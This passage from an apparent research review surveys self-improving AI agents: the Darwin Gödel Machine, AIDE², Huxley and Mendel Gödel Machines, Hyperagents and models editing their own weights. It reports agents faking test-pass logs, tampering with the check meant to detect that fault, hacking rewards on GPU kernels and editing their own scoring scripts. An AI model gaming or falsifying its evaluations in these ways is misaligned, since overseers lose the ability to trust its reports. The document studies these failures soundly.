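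With GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, the improvers got better over one to three rounds. One of them also beat the original improver on five tasks not used in the search, and raised the score on one type of logic puzzle from 21% to 75%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 more often suggested strategies such as replacing bits of text at random, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. It could have avoided this mistake by predicting how the strategy would affect the improver's own code.

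Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave a complete coding agent access to its own code. In each round, the best agent so far reviewed the results of earlier versions, then chose and wrote an improvement. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of tasks solved rose from 17% to 53% on a set of 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects. Progress was uneven, and the version before the one that reached 53% solved only 27%. Much of the early gain came from tools that made editing files faster and cheaper.

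The same method did little for maths and science questions. The agent could pass these to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks by itself at a high reasoning setting, but the whole agent averaged only 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra steps in the harness, meant to encourage reasoning, interrupted reasoning the model already did well. If they are right, the agent would have benefited from knowing what its language model could do on its own.

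The researchers also had to supply one piece of self-knowledge, that the running agent keeps using its old code after it edits a tool. They instructed a second language model to watch the agent and step in if it tried to test an edited tool by simply using it, since this would test the old version. The second model had to tell the agent to start a new copy or write a separate test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

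Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of the original Gödel machine with benchmark tests. They started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In the main experiment, it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system then repeated a cycle:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
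2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it can still edit code.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

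The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. For an agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n working offspring, the chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets about 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. Weak agents also keep a small chance of being chosen. This proved useful on SWE-bench, where the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

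After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the SWE-bench agent could now view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

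Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or simplified:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(The Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks that guided the search. The best agent scored lower on the full benchmark, probably in part because the search had favoured agents that did well on those 50.)

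Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because one bad edit then made every later edit harder. The version in which the original agent makes every edit is more relevant to self-knowledge. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on both benchmarks, which might suggest that agents have an advantage when they edit their own code. But the agents making the edits in the full system also got better at editing during the run. An agent that can replace one line is less likely to break a file than one that must rewrite all of it. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having an improved agent edit a different agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test. They report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three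 runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The agent also did not diagnose its own failures; o1 did, using instructions in which people had written some of what it needed to know. For example, they told o1 that the agent was very good at choosing the right tool by itself, so a proposal should not force it to use a particular one, and that a certain kind of loop could make the agent get stuck. On SWE-bench, o1 could also read the hidden tests for the failed task, which the agent never saw while attempting it. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than other models available at the time, but they see no fundamental reason why an agent could not do this analysis itself.

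The improvements found on SWE-bench did not depend much on the model inside the agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. They make the same claim about the Polyglot improvements, which the search found by testing agents that ran on o3-mini, but the evidence is much weaker. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those improvements raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Many of them may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude did not share.

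*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes a serious failure of self-assessment. An agent sometimes wrote a false log showing that all its tests had passed, when it had never run them. It later read the log and took it as proof that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to see whether the system could cure this fault, scoring agents out of 2 for avoiding it. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another got a perfect score after two edits by interfering with how the check detected the fault, while the fault remained. Researchers discovered this by reading the edits. Part of the check relied on code that the agent could change, so the evaluation was not fully external. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents cheated this way more often when they could read the check's code.

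### AIDE²

In September 2026, researchers at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, presented a more ambitious system called AIDE², whose agents do machine-learning research and related programming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to improve. It writes and tests new versions until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its language model and the computers that run its code. Then it submits one version. Some tasks involve training a model, some involve finding good solutions to puzzles like those in programming contests, and others involve improving another agent's harness.

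The agent sees only a public score while it works, but a private score, based on data it never sees, measures the quality of its submission. Suppose one agent keeps adjusting a model until it gets 90% of the public examples right, but it gets only 80% of the private ones. Another agent's model gets 87% and 85%. The second agent earns the better private score, although the first had the higher public score. An agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

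In the outer loop, a separate agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents, then rewrites the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, the outer agent rewrites that version next. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a new version can't get a higher grade just by using a larger budget.

The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an older Weco system. Over 8 days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted 7, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which humans had engineered over two years, had a grade of 0.749. Two more runs accepted 2 and 4 rewrites. In the main run, about one proposal in 14 succeeded, compared with one in 35 in Karpathy's autoresearch, but each test required far more computation because a whole research agent had to run on many tasks.

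The grades are noisy. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, while Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the seven may have been lucky. Results on four outside benchmarks, which had no influence on the search, are therefore more convincing. The number in each agent's name is the step at which it appeared, and the ± figures are standard errors:

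| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

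AIDE₈₅, the final agent, did better than AIDE₀ on all four. Its advantage over the human-engineered agent is clear on ALE-Bench, but negligible on FML-Bench and small enough to be luck on MLE-Bench. The weather result is striking because the tasks that guided the search included nothing like it. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting model's numerical method in every run, while AIDE₀ and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution in one run at most. But this was one task, with three runs per agent. AIDE₄₇ did slightly better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the benchmarks, so the later rewrites didn't help with everything.

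### What AIDE₈₅ changed

AIDE₀ always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried could descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ labels each draft with one of five strategies, including a conservative one, an aggressive rewrite and a combination of several models. It usually favours strategies that have worked well or that it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy, which lets it change approach when one stops producing gains, without starting over.

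AIDE₀ put all its earlier solutions and their output into each prompt for a new solution, and some runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the language model. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, which leaves money for more attempts.

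AIDE₈₅ adds as many as three recurring error messages to its prompts when at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs. This record of its own mistakes is a small self-model. Nobody had told the outer loop to give its agents self-knowledge, so the case offers some support for the idea that self-models arise during improvement, though the agent that proposed the change had already learned a lot about how people build such systems.

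Srikanth and colleagues did not test AIDE₈₅ without its error record, and they say it is unclear which components matter. At least one component, a rule meant to stop the agent from submitting a lucky result, has no effect on which candidate it submits. The rule lowers each candidate's score according to its distance from the middle of the top group, but this never changes the candidates' order. Someone who understood the rule could have worked this out without running it. The loop kept the rule anyway, which shows that a system can improve while it contains code based on a mistaken idea of how the system works.

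Another change in AIDE₈₅ patched one task's private scoring script, which had crashed on all its test cases if a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But an agent that can repair its own scoring script might also be able to corrupt it, so the evaluation was less independent of the agent than the design suggests. The repair may also explain part of the rise in the grade, though it could not explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

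### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues tested for reward hacking on writing GPU kernels, a type of task that the search had not used. Each agent tried to make a kernel run faster in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernel into the training code of a small neural network. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in the isolated test but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

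By this measure, AIDE₀ hacked 55% of the time, AIDE₄₇ and the human-engineered agent both 39%, and AIDE₈₅ 32%. There were 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the drop from 55% to 32% means 9 fewer cases, and AIDE₈₅ had only 3 fewer than the human-engineered agent. The measure also doesn't capture intent, since a kernel that works only for the input in the isolated test could be an unintended failure to generalise.

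The experiment does not identify which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is a reminder that AIDE₈₅ adds whenever it prompts its language model for code. The reminder says that hidden data will determine the score and that robust solutions are better, which gives the model a little situational awareness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cheated more when they could see how a check worked, but an agent that knows only that a hidden test exists has less to exploit and a reason to write code that works generally.

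Selecting on private scores may also have helped. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had higher public scores than the best agent so far, so a loop that selected on public scores would have accepted them.

### The ignition test

Weco's human-engineered agent wrote all 99 proposals in the main run. It improved the research agents but did not get better itself, so the main run was not recursive by the strict definition of Chen, Zhu and Zheng, which requires the improvement procedure to improve too.

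In what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues examined whether an evolved agent would operate the outer loop better than the human-engineered agent. They compared three runs of 50 steps with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop against three with the human-engineered agent. All six runs began by rewriting AIDE₄₇. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. The average approached its final level after roughly 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and 40 with the human-engineered agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive because results varied so much between runs. They judged the cost of enough further runs to be prohibitive.

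The test also bears on whether agents benefit from working on their own code. AIDE₄₇ began its runs by editing the harness it was using, while the human-engineered agent edited one it was not using. A very large advantage from this would probably have been visible in the final grades, but a moderate one could easily go undetected in three runs, and the two agents also differ in general skill.

### What the improvers knew

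The improver in AIDE² resembles an engineer reading another system's code, even when AIDE² seems to work on itself. In the main run, the outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model from a different company. Any introspective access Claude had to its own states would not have given it information about Gemini's. The improver worked from code, results and grades, and an outsider with the same files could have made the same proposals. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that an AI system can improve a harness without introspective access.

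These experiments are weaker evidence about self-models in general, because the improver had plenty of information about the agent it was editing. None of them withheld the agent's code and logs from the improver to measure how much they helped. Zelikman and colleagues did withhold the scoring function's code, and GPT-4 produced fewer substantial improvements when it was given only an English description of the function.

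Much of the improver's knowledge in AIDE² was general, and its rejected proposals include many established methods. Keeping separate populations of solutions that occasionally exchange members lowered the grade by 0.021, and asking a language model to judge solutions in pairs lowered it by 0.090. The improver proposed sensible ideas but often couldn't tell which would suit this particular research agent. It did say that its attempts to combine several answers failed because the extra language model calls used money that could have paid for more search. A more accurate model of how the research agent used its budget might have prevented some of the 92 failures in the main run.

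The useful information also carried over to other language models. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in AIDE₈₅'s harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1796 in AIDE₀'s harness. The improver had evidently found information that helps research agents in general, at least on this benchmark. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and Fable 5 did about equally well in either harness.

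People set the most important parts of these loops. In AIDE², they chose the tasks, private data, budgets, both language models, the agent that ran the outer loop and the rule for accepting a rewrite. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they chose the benchmarks, wrote the instructions for diagnosis and decided how the archive worked. The agents didn't need stable goals, because the loops kept selecting for the same scores whatever the agents were like.

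Human judgement has had a similar role since the early days of the field. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. In AIDE², people used their judgement before the run to choose the tests, then left the loop alone for eight days. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, argues in a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026) that automated search makes it more valuable to be good at designing what agents optimise against.

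Zhang and colleagues could have let their agents edit the archive and the rule for choosing parents, since these are also code, but kept both fixed because their computing budget was limited. They warn that evolving these too could take exponentially more computation for the same gains. Two later systems changed this part of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do, and Hyperagents lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes the rewrites.

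## Experiments on whether a system gets better at improving itself

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine treats self-modification as a coding task, so a better coder should also be better at rewriting its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that this assumption fails for most tasks other than coding. An agent that learns to write better poems won't necessarily get better at editing the program that writes them. Even in coding, fixing a bug that somebody has described is different from finding an agent's weakness and choosing a change that later changes can build on.

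A self-model could help with that choice if it predicted how good an agent's descendants would be. This is harder than ordinary self-assessment because the descendants do not exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates something similar from outside the agent.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine builds a family tree of coding agents, each an edited copy of its parent. Its developers found that an agent's benchmark score doesn't always match how well its descendants perform, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng note. A search that keeps editing the highest scorers may therefore waste effort on agents whose descendants perform poorly. For example, an agent might score well because of a shortcut that makes its code hard to extend.

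The machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure is called clade metaproductivity, and the machine estimates it by pooling the test results of everyone in the clade. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe how this guides the search. Each agent gets a probability distribution over possible success rates:

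Beta(κ(1 + clade successes), κ(1 + clade failures))

The distribution narrows as results accumulate, and a larger κ makes it narrower still. The search draws one random number from each agent's distribution and edits the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results have wide distributions, so they sometimes get the highest draw, and editing them can provide more evidence of their ability.

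Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children have solved only 3 of 10 each. Agent B has solved 4 of 10, and its two children 7 of 10 each. A's own score is higher, but its clade has solved 12 of 30 tasks, compared with 18 of 30 for B's. With κ at 1, B's draw is higher than A's about 94% of the time.

The search also divides its budget between testing existing agents and creating new ones. It creates a new agent when N^α is at least the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of task attempts so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a tree of 10 agents gets its eleventh at 100 attempts and its twelfth at 121. When N^α is less than the number of agents, the search tests an existing agent on another task, chosen by the same kind of draw but using only each agent's own results.

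The machine's developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, access to the true clade metaproductivity would be enough to simulate how Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would behave. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on without it. A system with the true productivity of each possible line of successors could compare those values and would not need the proof.

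But the theorem applies to the true value, and the search has only an estimate from a limited number of tests. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is at first just its own benchmark score, the unreliable guide that the method was meant to replace. Pooling also mixes an agent's skill at its tasks with its skill at producing improvements. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and its two children solve 45% each, while another agent solves 20% and its two children solve 40% each. If all six take the same number of tests, the first agent's clade has the higher pooled score, 47% against 33%, although only the second agent produced children better than itself.

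A good self-model would have to predict the agent's clade metaproductivity. The search instead estimates it from test results of the agent's descendants, and the agent doesn't need to know the estimate. Statistics gathered from outside the agent can therefore partly replace a self-model. But someone has to build and test descendants first, whereas an agent that could predict their quality would make those tests unnecessary.

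### Comparing tasks and lineages

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this search but gives the agent more information when it edits itself. In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, each edit responds to one attempt at one task, usually a failed one. The failure may come from a lasting weakness in the agent or from something peculiar to the task, so Liu and colleagues added two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failed attempt with another lineage's attempt at the same task. The search has already recorded these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

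Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this should help. They treat an agent as a list of features, each either right or wrong, and assume that a task succeeds only if every feature it depends on is right. The chance that an edit fixes a fault is then

chance of a fix = s × share of the suspected features that are really faulty

where s is the chance of repairing a faulty feature once the agent has picked it. Suppose s is 60% and a failed task depends on five features, one of them faulty. The agent has a one in five chance of picking the right feature, so the chance of a fix is 12%. If a second failed task has the same cause and shares only two of the five features, the agent has two suspects left and the chance rises to 30%. Liu and colleagues prove that both comparisons raise the chance of a fix, provided that the comparisons are sound. Two failures with unrelated causes could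 point the agent to a feature that works perfectly well.

In their main experiment, the machine evolved a harness for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and raised the model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The search had used those tasks, so benchmarks it had not used are a better test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report gains of 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, two such sets of software problems. The harness that the Huxley-Gödel method evolved for comparison lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

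This is some evidence that better information about an agent leads to better edits. A self-model should include the weaknesses that recur across an agent's own attempts. However, the Mendel machine also tests its agents more often on tasks that some earlier agent has failed, which may account for part of its advantage. As with AIDE², the edits didn't require introspective access.

### Making the improver editable

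In all these machines, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into edits. Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work, and a meta agent, the improver, that rewrites the program, including itself.

The experiments started with a very simple hyperagent. Its task agent sent each problem to a language model and returned the reply. Its improver had tools for running commands and editing files, and was given the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. Its only instruction was to modify any part of the code. The hyperagent could not edit the language models, the tests, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents, because these were kept outside its program.

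One task was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. Another was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent had to write rewards that made the robot walk forward. In the final test, it had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. A reward based directly on height teaches the robot to stand tall, but the robot can get higher if it learns to jump.

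Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the system five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on tasks kept out of the search, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system, with an editable improver | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improver fixed at its starting version | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
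| No archive of earlier agents | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Much of the difference between 0.710 and 0.0 comes from formatting. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its decisions in the form that the scoring code expected. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the interface and say the underlying model may well have had some ability to judge papers. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so giving the same answer every time, in the right format, would score about 0.5. The improvement in judgement is probably closer to the difference between 0.5 and 0.7.

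Still, the fixed improver failed to solve even the formatting problem in most runs. Formatting affected the robot results less, although an agent that failed at formatting in paper review could also miss full testing on the robot task. An editable improver helped on the robot task too, and the full system nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump.

The last row of the table suggests that the improver's quality matters more than whether people or the system itself improved it. For that version, people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for diagnosing failures to suit the new tasks. It scored lower than the full system, but the differences were not statistically significant. Hyperagents had no advantage in coding, where the original instructions already worked well. They scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

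### Moving an improver to a new task

A better improver should be useful on tasks it has never encountered. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues defined improvement@k, or imp@k. They take an improver, stop it from changing any further, and let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting agent. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The best new agent is chosen using validation tasks that are separate from the test. If an improver starts with an agent that scores 0.20 on the test and its best agent after 50 rounds scores 0.45, its imp@50 is the difference, 0.25.

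The new task was grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and the improvers had evolved on paper review and robot rewards. To choose which agent to carry over from each earlier run, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent's descendants had improved on it, weighting a child's gain by 0.6, a grandchild's by 0.36, and so on. Because this measure subtracts the agent's own score, it avoids rewarding an agent merely for passing on good code, as the Huxley-Gödel pool can.

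They then carried over both parts of the hyperagent, one part or neither, and replaced anything left behind with its starting version:

| Carried over | Median imp@50 | The five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

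The evolved improver accounts for almost all of the benefit, and it worked in every run. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task. These results are the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system became better at producing improvements as well as at its tasks.

The starting agents again scored zero because of their output format, which inflates imp@50. According to an estimate in one evolved grader's notes, about 35% of solutions deserved full marks and another 35% deserved none, so giving every solution the same grade in the right format might score about 0.35. The evolved improvers got well above that, close to the 0.670 scored by a human-designed grader.

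The head start did not last, though. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, the runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

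### What counts as recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a definition that makes the standard for recursion more precise. A system shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

- It helps to produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would change how the successor is produced.
- The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and the same information.

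Sunehag calls a process recursive improvement when such gains continue from one successor to the next. He measures each improvement relative to the system that made it, because a fixed score can become easier to reach even when further progress does not. Suppose a system uses 1,000 hours of computing to reduce its error rate by a tenth. If its successor reduces its own, lower error rate by a tenth in 800 hours, that is a recursive gain. If the successor needs 1,200 hours, the systems are still improving, but each improvement takes more computing.

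Neither condition involves self-knowledge, and one of Sunehag's examples meets both without it. A program searches an unordered catalogue of binary words by repeatedly splitting it into groups, which it keeps for later searches. Over a chosen sequence of requests, each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the round before. If a round's first split is undone, the next round takes as much work as that one did, so the reduction comes from the program's earlier work. The groups give the program information about the catalogue, and it never has to predict anything about itself. The example shows that recursive gain doesn't always require a self-model, although it covers only a simple program and a finite sequence of requests.

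Hyperagents come close to meeting Sunehag's definition, but the experiment does not count work as the definition requires. Zhang and colleagues gave every improver 50 rounds, but an evolved improver could call its language model more often in each round, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage might come from using more computation. They also measured how well it improved agents for a new task, which may differ from how well it could improve its own successor.

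Few other studies get this close. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit covered papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in their title or abstract. Their search found 173 papers, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. They identified 90 studies that ran an improvement loop and called it recursive self-improvement, and 26 of these claimed a better improver. The 26 offered different kinds of evidence:

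| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same starting system, equal budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same starting system, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
| A run with a changing improver against a run with a fixed one | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

In 22 of the 23 studies that made a comparison, the proposed method did better. But many of the comparisons cannot show that a later improver is better than an earlier one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two starting systems that both score zero. Any improver would raise the score of the first by 0.1 and the score of the second by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later improver will seem far better even though the two are equally good.

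The same problem affects comparisons between a changing improver and a fixed one, such as the ablation in *Hyperagents*. After a few rounds, the two improvers are working on different agents. Letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but possibly because it reached agents that were easier to improve. The test that carried over only the improver avoids this problem because every improver began with the same task agent. The audit had criticised the transfer experiment for moving the improver and the task agent together, and the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* includes the separate test.

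When researchers make the stricter comparison, the results vary. In MetaRSI, an updated improver added 7.2 points to a starting system, while the original improver added 4.9 points to the same system. AIDE²'s ignition test, which also gave both improvers the same start, was inconclusive. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete runs of their loop. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI assistant did the initial coding of the papers. A third reader examined 177 disagreements between the assistant and a human coder, and sided with the human in 174. An independent coder checked the comparisons in the table.

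### Whether records about themselves helped

The evolved hyperagents collected a lot of information about themselves without being asked to. They added a tracker that recorded each version's score and calculated whether recent versions were improving, and a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and the plan was to combine them. Some hyperagents also added a check for one-sided answers. After this check flagged the agent that accepted 99% of papers, a correction raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

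These records are self-models, because the improver used them to predict which changes would help. They were not always accurate. After the improver had recorded harshness as a problem in the memory, its next changes overcorrected. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver had correctly identified an earlier version's fault but misjudged the effect of its correction, and testing revealed the mistake.

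Zhang and colleagues think that the memory and tracker help explain why the evolved improvers worked on a new task. This is plausible because the starting improver had access to earlier results but no instruction to use them, while later versions analysed those results before making changes. But the explanation comes from reading the evolved code. The ablation can't separate the effect of the memory and tracker from that of the other changes, including any better prompts, tools or error handling, because it replaced the whole editable improver with its starting version.

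Some of the useful changes probably came from general knowledge. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the initially random rule for choosing parents. In all five runs, the hyperagents introduced variants of a standard method that balances choosing high-scoring options against trying ones the search has seldom tried. A language model could have learned this method from textbooks, without any information about the agent it is editing. The average score across the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule that people had written, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

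The ablations therefore show that an editable improver helped, but not that an accurate self-model did. To test that, researchers could take an evolved improver and change only its records. One copy would keep its true history, another would have no history, and a third would have a history with the scores shuffled between versions. If the true history led to better edits than the shuffled one, accuracy would matter. If both led to equally good edits, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as writing a plan before editing.

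Researchers could also check the predictions that some systems already make. After version 66 failed, the hyperagent recorded in its memory a target of 62% to 64% accuracy for its next change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that starts each round with a written hypothesis, with the expected improvement and a result that would count against it. The system improved its harness on several text-based games, by 39.3 percentage points on one of them, but made no progress on the much harder game NetHack. Those gains are relative to the starting harness, so they don't show whether the hypotheses helped. Comparing each prediction with the score that followed would show how accurate the self-model was and whether more accurate predictions went with better edits.

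## An experiment in which a model edits its own weights

The agents in these experiments could rewrite a harness, but the weights of the language model inside it stayed the same. In November 2026, several groups showed that language models can also improve a network by editing its weights directly.

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about it so far. Each layer uses its weights to calculate something from the hidden states and adds the result to them. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, but the hidden states change with the text.

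In the first of these experiments, one model edited another's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 0.8 billion weights that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. GPT-6 could not use gradients, the calculations that determine which way ordinary training adjusts each weight. By editing 0.016% of the weights, it raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor, and the small model scored 58.1%. Neither editor could have had introspective access to the small model, so code access and skill were enough to produce these gains.

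### Giving a model its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, made the editor and the edited model the same. They used four Qwen3.5 models, with about 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model was told that the weights were its own and that it should edit them to get better at competition maths. It also received its graded answers to 256 practice problems. At each turn, it could do one of three things:

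- run code that reads, analyses or replaces weights
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
- read the hidden states that the weights produce on texts of its choice

Each session allowed 200 code runs, plus 20 runs of the network shared between the other two actions. The software blocked gradients and also optimisers, which adjust weights in training. The model's edits affected only the version it was testing, and the model kept running on its original weights throughout the session.

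In a paired test, the edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices a model makes as it writes. Pairing removes much of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others. Some randomness remains, because the same weights and seed don't always produce the same answer. In one test of 117 pairs, the model was right only with the edit in 14 pairs and only without it in 4, a net gain of 10, or 8.5 percentage points.

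Fan and colleagues supplied part of the method themselves. They instructed the model to look at its failed answers first and to keep an edit only if the edit helped on problems the model had not used to choose it. They also provided a ready-made function for one kind of edit.

### Four sizes of model

The 2B model made no edits to its weights. About 90% of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit. This is a basic error in a self-model, but the model's code was so poor that it might have failed even with an accurate one.

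The 4B model guessed at edits, such as adding random noise to its weights. In all 17 of its paired tests, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. It kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model also added noise, but it tested its edits only on problems that it already failed, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero on problems held out from every session.

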